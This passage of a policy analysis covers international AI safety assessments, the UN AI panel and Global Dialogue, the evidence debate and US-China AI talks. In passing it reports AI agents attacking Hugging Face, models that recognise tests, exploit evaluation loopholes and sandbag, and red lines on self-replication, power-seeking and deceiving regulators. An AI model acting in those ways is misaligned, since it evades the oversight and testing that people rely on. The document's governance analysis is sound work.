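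The International AI Safety Report records most disagreements in its text. For example, the 2026 summary states that some economists expect new work to make up for job losses, while others fear lower employment and wages. It doesn't give the number of economists on each side, so a minister can't tell how widely each view is held. Panel members could also dissent by name in the interim version, and the Irish representative did, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

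The assessment recommends no policies, and the panel endorses none. Pouget and colleagues explain that an assessment keeps its scientific credibility by informing policy without prescribing it. This also makes it easier for rival governments to take part, because nominating an expert does not commit them to anything. Bengio tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate, and he was speaking as a researcher when he told Transformer that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Still, a sceptical government may doubt that he can entirely set aside his policy views when he has the last word on the evidence.

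Another weakness is the report's limited access to information. Companies hold much of the newest information, but the interim version relied on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft did comment on drafts of both full editions, and OpenAI commented on the second. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is listed as a reviewer for 2025 but not for 2026.

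Critics have also questioned the report's scope. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the first full edition dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The second edition was narrower still, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. This was partly because the UN was setting up a scientific panel with a wider remit.

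### One government fewer

Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated experts for the 2025 edition. The American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce and the Chinese one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine also took part, but Russia did not.

The panel for the 2026 edition represented the same countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final text. They probably decided late, because Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) still counted 30 countries in November.

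The US government did not explain its decision. At the New Delhi summit Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and criticised policies built on "speculative risks". The assessment does not set rules or recommend policy, but that neutrality was not enough to keep the US government's support. American researchers and companies kept contributing, so the text probably lost little in quality. But it is now less useful to diplomats, who can no longer tell an American delegation that its own government helped produce it.

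### What the 2025 edition expected

The best-known statement about the future in the first full edition is that capabilities "could advance slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted in its summary. The wording was honest, because the experts disagreed. But almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved it wrong, and a foreign ministry could not have planned around it.

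The experts were more specific about agents. They expected sophisticated agents to use computers to complete longer projects than the systems of the time could, bringing new benefits and new risks. They were right. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the experts had not said how much longer the projects would be, or by when, so a reader in January 2025 could not tell whether to prepare for 2026 or 2030.

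The most useful passage is a note that Bengio alone added before publication. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than expected on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, with possible consequences for cyberattacks. AISI's later measurements support him, since its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7. Bengio's note had no numbers either, but readers could see from it which way to revise the rest of the text.

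The 2026 edition contains forecasts that people can check. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 percent success, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, they wrote, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of November 2025. Counting from then, the trend would reach three hours around June 2027. AI reached that length in METR's measurements in May 2026, three months after publication and about a year ahead of the trend.

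The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead highlighted that AI could complete "some" software tasks that take a programmer multiple hours. Both figures can be correct, because models succeed less often at longer tasks. But an official who had read only the press release would have been better prepared for May than one who had read the full text.

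The 2026 edition said that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, the UN panel published a brief on loss of control. Bengio, who co-chairs that panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different definitions. In the 2026 edition, loss of control means that nobody has a clear way to regain control, and people did stop the attack. The UN panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A diplomat who wants to know whether the danger has grown since February has to account for this difference.

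### Four scenarios for 2030

For the 2026 edition the OECD described four ways in which AI might develop.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need close supervision | The speed of airliners, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that remember, correct errors and work on a computer | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
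| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | The doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work, though mostly not at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and does not give their probabilities. They cover the same range as the earlier "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" but add a description of each speed, which diplomats can use to sort proposals. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be worth having in all four scenarios, since there were already incidents to report in 2026. Limits on AI systems that do AI research would matter most if progress accelerates, so negotiators could draft them now and keep them in case they are needed.

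Diplomats can also watch for events that make a scenario less likely. By the end of 2026, models could already do some tasks that take experts many hours, at least in hacking. The first description would therefore still fit in 2030 only if progress stalled almost at once. At the other end of the range, a month of work is about 170 hours. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach 170 hours in September 2029. AISI estimates that METR's software measure doubles every 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 months for hacking tasks. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would reach 170 hours in May 2028. These dates apply only to software tasks, but a delegation can compare each new measurement with them.

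A separate pilot study comes closest to giving a probability. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Governments could agree in advance to meet if AI reached that level, whatever they think of the odds today.

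### From evidence to print

The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, according to the *International AI safety report 2025* page of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. That was 55 days after the writers had finished. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025 and went to print on 3 February 2026, at least 65 days after the latest evidence it used. Two months is fast for a text that so many people review, but the second edition was no faster than the first.

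The short updates reduced a different delay, the wait for the next publication. Without them, the newest evidence readers had would have been 14 months old when the second edition came out. The October update cut the longest wait to a little over ten months. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about eightfold in 14 months and between four and five times in ten. The November update helped less because it was about safeguards. In June 2026 the Australian department revised its page on the *First key update* (2025) and still counted only two updates, both from 2025. By then Mythos Preview had far exceeded the trends that the February edition described.

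For the timing test, the first warning can be the May 2023 statement in which Bengio and hundreds of others called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. An earlier date would not change the result. The date of need is again April 2026.

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | May 2023 to April 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| Start delay | May to November 2023 | 6 months |
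| Preparation time | November 2023 to January 2025 | 1 year 2 months |

The assessment was ready 15 months before governments needed it, which makes it one of the few early successes in AI diplomacy. But a document that requires nothing of anyone is easy to finish in time, and governments had not agreed on how to act on this shared account of the risks.

### The case for following the evidence

Bengio's team wrote the assessment to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between making rules too early, with too little evidence, and waiting too long for proof. The choice is hard because AI changes within months, while researchers need much longer to learn how it affects society. In July 2026 the UN panel put more weight on the risk of waiting, warning that firm evidence may arrive too late for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary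 report on AI governance* (2026).

Twenty researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, argued for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a position paper from the same year, proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, work out what scientists agree on. The paper draws on medicine and public health, where officials have long used formal methods to grade the evidence for a treatment.

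The best reason for this view is that AI is easy to misjudge. A model that scores 90 percent on a programming test may still be unable to build working software, so a rule based on the score could restrict something harmless. New capabilities also take time to reach the public. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches doctors in a study often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Regulators can use those years to see how it performs. This argument is weaker for hacking, because attackers don't have to wait for a regulator's approval.

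Kratsios made a harsher, more political version of the argument in New Delhi. He said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. The first claim is plausible, since a large company can afford paperwork that would put a small one out of business. But that objection applies to any expensive rule, including one supported by good evidence.

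### The case against waiting for it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policymakers need evidence but object to setting the standard of evidence so high that it decides the outcome. They first argue that a high standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Fraud with fake voices produces victims and police records, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers have only models, laboratory studies and theory, as the 2026 edition acknowledges. A government that insists on documented harm will regulate the fraud and ignore the possible catastrophe, however likely or severe.

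Their second argument is that in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for "evidence-based policy" served to play down the urgency, delay regulation and protect industry. AI developers might have a similar incentive. If nobody can regulate a company until there is evidence of danger, and the company controls access to its models, it benefits from not looking very hard for that evidence.

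The first argument is stronger because it would hold even if everyone were honest. The historical argument shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but tobacco companies disputed studies that already existed, whereas much of the evidence about AI did not exist in 2025. Casper and colleagues also chose two cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and the European Environment Agency's collection of late lessons has the same weakness.

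### Rules that produce evidence

Both sides can accept a middle position, in which governments begin with rules designed to gather information. Casper and colleagues propose this themselves, saying the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 goals that would serve this aim, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more. The group in *Science* also asked how policy could help produce evidence faster, so the two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the two full editions of the assessment.

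A reporting duty gives earlier warning if the danger is real and is a fairly small burden if it is not. It is also easy to repeal, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct. But information alone does not prevent harm. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and no government had agreed in advance how to respond to such a result.

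In an "if-then" commitment, the parties agree now on a dangerous capability and on what they will do if a test finds it, so that they can negotiate early and act only once there is evidence. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the approach in his foreword to the 2026 edition. But it depends on reliable tests, and the same edition warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and find loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous model might therefore pass, and the parties would take the result as a reason to do nothing.

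Governments also disagree about whether to collect evidence together. In September and October 2026, France asked the other G7 countries to set up a group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which cites Politico Europe, the United States would not join the other six in a statement and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. The ministers met after a summer of documented attacks by AI agents, so a lack of evidence was very unlikely to be the obstacle. Washington may have preferred evidence that it controlled. France planned to try again in December and meanwhile to pursue the idea within Europe.

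## The UN scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

About thirty countries back the International AI Safety Report, and one government wrote its procedures. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with a much wider membership. One is a panel of scientists who assess AI, and the other is a yearly meeting where all 193 member states can discuss it. The United States opposed the panel and sent only an adviser to the first meeting.

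### Two bodies and one calendar

The idea came from the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, this group spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a scientific basis. In September 2024 states promised to create the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. They then negotiated the terms and adopted them on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

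The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research in an annual scientific assessment and can add briefs on single subjects. Its work is meant to inform policy, but it is not allowed to recommend any. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year. Two ambassadors chair the meeting and summarize it, so delegates do not have to negotiate a final text.

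Keeping the panel separate from the Global Dialogue protects the scientists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. Sweden kept the seismologists' group out of politics in 1976 for much the same reason.

The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which meets alongside larger UN events so that delegates are already in town. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027. The scientists also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. They have promised to consider the Dialogue's conclusions and accept new tasks from member states, so governments can influence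 what the panel studies without influencing its findings.

In the first round, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, which gave delegates five days to read it before the Dialogue opened on 6 July. The panel released the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the report's web page offered the full text only in English and French.

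### Forty scientists and two votes against

Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call that drew candidates from about 140 countries. He proposed 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026. They come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members are from Africa. Russia, which took no part in the International AI Safety Report, has one.

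The panel's members work in universities, companies, governments and civil society, but they serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

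The panel has no power to dictate anything, so the objection seems aimed at what might follow. That concern is not unreasonable, because demanding rules could be easier once every government has received an account of the risks. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered the objection by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic and social problems. Her answer shows that the UN is entitled to discuss AI, but not that it will do so well.

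### A report in four months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July. In between, the members met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or staff.

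Because the panel worked quickly, its members left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas Bengio's other team consults them beforehand. The panel calls the text preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told delegates that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence, and that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A text written this way is unlikely to exaggerate, but it may leave out a serious danger that still has little evidence behind it. The panel did report disagreement among economists. Some expect AI to raise productivity by less than one percent over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply.

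### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were improving rapidly, and at an accelerating rate in some areas. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. This is a wide range, since it implies growth of 3.3-fold to 8-fold in a year. The panel expected that, if the trend continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

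The panel also outlined short-, medium- and long-term periods, with self-improving agents in the long term, but it gave no dates, so these are not capability forecasts.

The panel was more useful in explaining why evidence arrives too late, the central problem in the evidence dilemma. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that government experts see. A model may have memorized the answers to a public test, or the test may have become too easy to show which of two capable models is better. Models that recognize a test could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly.

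The panel nevertheless called the problem "serious but not insurmountable". It described several remedies:

- Testers can have models carry out tasks in a realistic environment instead of answering questions, although such tests cost more to build.
- Trusted outside evaluators can examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, if the developer lets them in.
- Developers and users can report incidents and other problems after a model's release.

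Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these for states to agree on, because it does not require a company to open its models to foreigners. But it produces evidence only after something has gone wrong.

The panel said that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess frontier models. American institutions had about 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and Chinese institutions had 15 percent. Citing UN figures, the panel also said that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took no part in major discussions of AI governance.

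These countries cannot rely only on tests done in London or Washington. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and their safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language. It suggested creating national and regional AI safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. For a small country, sharing a regional institute is more realistic than running its own.

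### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 people in all. By that count, 30 of the countries entitled to take part sent no delegation.

Guterres made the most visible use of the panel's work, drawing three warnings from it in his opening speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript: AI was advancing too fast for institutions, a few companies and countries held most of the power over it, and people could no longer easily tell what was true. He then called for measures that the panel had not proposed: common minimum standards and testing methods for frontier systems, a pledge by companies on child safety, and a fund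 to give poorer countries skills, data and computing power.

The scientists did not keep entirely to the evidence either. Bengio reminded delegates that policy was their job, but added that in his opinion the current path was "seriously dangerous" and member states needed to wake up. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, and asked them not to wait for certainty. Although both were open about what they were doing, a government that distrusts the panel could quote these speeches as proof that its co-chairs have a policy in mind.

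Delegates seem to have disagreed more about priorities than about the panel's findings. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, who emphasized adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. On the second day, a speaker who works with AI companies worried that rules would be outdated by the time they were finished, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Another speaker wanted to build on twenty years of internet governance and use human rights law as the common standard.

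The clearest division had appeared before the meeting, in more than 1,500 written submissions from six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments represent countries that use AI made elsewhere, so a rule about training frontier models would give them little to do, whereas money for computers and skills would help them immediately. Unlike companies and campaigners, governments also have to answer to voters if computers or skills are lacking.

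The panel's findings suggest that the priorities of capacity and safety overlap. A country that learns to test a model in its own languages gains both. If supporters of safety want more governments to take part in agreements on frontier AI, paying for this testing would be a good start.

The co-chairs' summary shows which findings diplomats could agree to repeat. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of emerging convergence:

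- AI is promising for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

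One of the panel's main findings, that capacity matters as well as access, reached the diplomats' text. But none of the four areas mentions the speed of progress or the testing of frontier models, although the panel had warned about both and Guterres had asked for common standards. The co-chairs may have left these subjects out because delegates disagreed more about them.

### After the meeting

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, four days after the delegates left Geneva. The Dialogue could not respond, because its next session is in May 2027. If the growth rates the panel reported continue, AI will be able to complete software tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by then as it could in July 2026.

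The panel could react sooner. In September it published its brief on loss of control, a subject that was not among the examples of future briefs it gave in July. A scientific body that can choose its own subjects and publication dates is therefore some help even when the diplomatic calendar is fixed. However, governments had no meeting at that time where they could receive the brief.

Opinions of the first session were mixed. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called it a rare opportunity as other options for cooperation were shrinking. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organized later in July, several participants saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

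The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, while the panel's members serve until 2029. If states do not extend the Dialogue, the panel's scientists will lose the meeting they write for. The May session coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, which would be a natural occasion to extend the Dialogue. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has said that one or two rounds are not enough. But Guterres, who promoted both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026.

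### Approving the people or approving the text

People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both review existing research and avoid recommending policies, but governments control them differently.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scientists | Governments and other organizations nominate them, and an elected bureau selects | The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
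| Approval of the text | Governments approve each summary line by line | The 40 members decide |
| Time needed | Five to seven years for a full report | About four months for the preliminary report, then one report a year |
| Size | Thousands of volunteers | 40 members, with a small staff |

Governments in effect approve the text of the climate reports, but for the AI report they approve only the people who write it. A government that dislikes the AI panel's findings can therefore say that it never agreed to them.

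The climate panel's usual timetable would be too slow for AI. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow almost 400-fold in the five years spent on a report. But government approval does not have to take that long. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, two years after it was founded, and states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992.

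A compromise would be to leave the full AI report to the scientists and ask the Dialogue to approve one or two pages of findings. These might cover how fast capabilities are growing and what nobody can yet measure. Delegates could debate a text that short in two days. But a single government might block even this, and the failure would then get more attention than the report. Until the United States participates more, it is probably safer to keep the scientists' findings independent of government approval.

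### The Secretary-General's own scientists

Guterres already had a Scientific Advisory Board, which he set up in 2023 with seven outside scientists, including Bengio, and the chief scientists of several UN organizations. The board advises the Secretary-General rather than member states, so the General Assembly does not vote on who sits on it or when it reports.

It writes short briefs on new science, including the one on mirror life. Its AI briefs have covered deception by AI systems and verification, meaning how one party could check another's claims about a frontier model. Verification matters more to diplomats because rivals seldom accept a limit they cannot check.

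The board and the panel overlap, but resolution 79/325 restricts only the panel and the Dialogue to civilian matters, so the board could advise on military uses of AI. However, the board's influence depends on the Secretary-General, and the next one may want different advice.

### Criticisms and replies

The first complaint about any new UN body is that it duplicates existing work. Duplication is hard on small foreign ministries, which cannot send an expert to everything. A survey presented in Geneva by an official of UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, gives the complaint some support. It covered 623 projects by 66 UN bodies to help countries build AI capacity, and only 87 of them, about one in seven, involved more than one body. In the same summer the ITU started a commission of company heads and national leaders, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish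 a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

The panel replied that the existing summits and networks were each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". This is a fair argument for the Dialogue, since no earlier forum on AI had been open to all UN members. It is a less convincing argument for the panel's work on frontier AI, which relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report and has the same scientist in a leading role. The panel adds most on languages, children, jobs and development, which that report left out or treated more briefly.

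A week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence. The members have promised not to take instructions, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on content, which partly addresses the concern. But Gill's UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat and will coordinate the next Dialogue. The panel described the UN as the foremost global forum on risks of this scale, and called a UN platform a promising place for talks with developers. The panel may be right, but it is not the best judge of these claims because the UN created and staffs it.

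The exclusion of military AI is harder to defend on scientific grounds. The panel described how new models had found flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, but its mandate did not allow it to consider how armed forces might use such models. Guterres told the Dialogue that AI crosses the line between civilian and military use, and in the same speech called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The best defence of the exclusion is political, since several major powers resist limits on military AI and a mandate that included it might never have passed. States also have a separate forum for autonomous weapons, though no panel of scientists advises it.

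The lack of American support matters beyond the vote itself because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. The panel relies on existing research, so it depends on what these companies publish, and the US government has no reason to press them to share more. However, the panel has two American members, and American researchers can contribute regardless of their government's position. The vote also showed that the United States could not stop other countries from commissioning an assessment.

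In Geneva, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, answered the charge of slowness by comparing generative AI with the internet. She said states took about a decade to hold a world summit on the internet after it began to reach homes and businesses in the early 1990s, but needed three years for generative AI. The timing test gives a less favorable result if the first warning is again the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and the date of need is April 2026.

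| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | May 2023 to April 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| Start delay | May 2023 to September 2024 | 1 year 4 months |
| Preparation time | September 2024 to July 2026 | 1 year 10 months |

The first official meeting counted here is the UN summit that adopted the Global Digital Compact. Counting from an earlier meeting would shorten the start delay and lengthen the preparation by the same amount. Either way, the panel's report and the Dialogue came three months late, and neither is a rule. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out 18 months before the panel's report because a few dozen countries could agree on its terms at a single summit. Negotiations among 193 states took much longer, but the states will not have to repeat all of that work for the next warning, since the panel already exists and can publish a brief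 within weeks.

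## The United States and China: from scientists' meetings to an official channel

All 193 UN members can speak in the Global Dialogue, but the United States and China could do more about frontier AI than the rest together. Their institutions have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Experts from the two countries have met privately about AI and security since 2019. Their governments first held talks on AI in May 2024, and in September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The usual model for the private meetings is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian fishing village where they began.

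### What Pugwash achieved

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Seven were American and three were Soviet. They were responding to a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier. At this and later Pugwash conferences, participants spoke in private and as individuals. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend. This requirement limited what they could say, but it meant officials in Moscow would hear what the Americans had said.

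The clearest evidence of influence comes from the talks on a nuclear test ban. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, scientists discussed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, mentioned the London meeting in a letter to President Kennedy about the idea. He offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The idea had reached both leaders within four months, but it did not settle their political dispute over the number of inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the treaty of 1963 left out underground tests.

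Historians disagree more about how much scientists' contacts influenced policy on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Many Soviet scientists found it odd to object to a defensive weapon, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in 1967. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives scientists' contacts much of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Sceptics point out that the defences were expensive and unlikely to work, which gave Soviet leaders other reasons to sign. The two explanations are compatible, since leaders who want to change a policy still need an argument for the change.

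The conferences also had political opponents. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed them as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but the prize does not show how much they contributed to any particular treaty.

### Scientists draw red lines for AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest successor to Pugwash in AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting. The participants publish a joint statement from each meeting, which most Track 2 groups don't do.

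| Meeting | Date | What the participants called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Red lines that require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses them; developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five specific red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Agreements between states on emergency preparedness, including the registration of models |
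| Shanghai | July 2025 | Red lines that others can verify; proof of safety from developers before release |

The Beijing statement is the most specific about dangerous capabilities. Its signatories wanted no AI system to be able to do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
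- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, so a tester could in principle find a violation before anyone is harmed. However, the signatories did not say what test would show that a system had crossed a line, or how large a "serious" loss had to be. They also gave no dates, so the list was not a capability forecast. The subjects were still well chosen. Two years later, AISI found a model that could take over a simulated company network, and governments could have agreed by then on a threshold to compare it with.

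Other meetings have been less public. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, with officials' knowledge. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that organises the dialogue, describes a round in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 participants. They worked through specific scenarios, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Comparing definitions is useful preparation for negotiators, because even the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report define the term differently.

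The two countries have also held a Track 1.5 dialogue since 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the third round, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, brought Chinese government agencies together with the Asia Society and other American participants. They discussed trade and political trust as well as AI.

### Officials meet, stop and start again

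Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two governments did agree on one point in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give anything up, since neither was known to have handed that decision to a machine. The agreement is not a treaty, unlike the ban on blinding lasers, which was also easy to accept.

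Official talks resumed under President Trump. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he and Xi agreed during his visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

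The first round took place in September, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, and the two sides agreed there to set up the incident channel, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Before the presidents met, Bessent said the discussions had covered AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the channel and further rounds of the dialogue.

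The governments did not have to agree on a name for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using the term artificial intelligence.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior leaders and a regular schedule. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that follow-up work will use the same mechanism. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the work on AI safety. The trade truce runs only until January 2027. Days before Trump and Xi met again in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing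 threatened countermeasures.

### The exchange due by November

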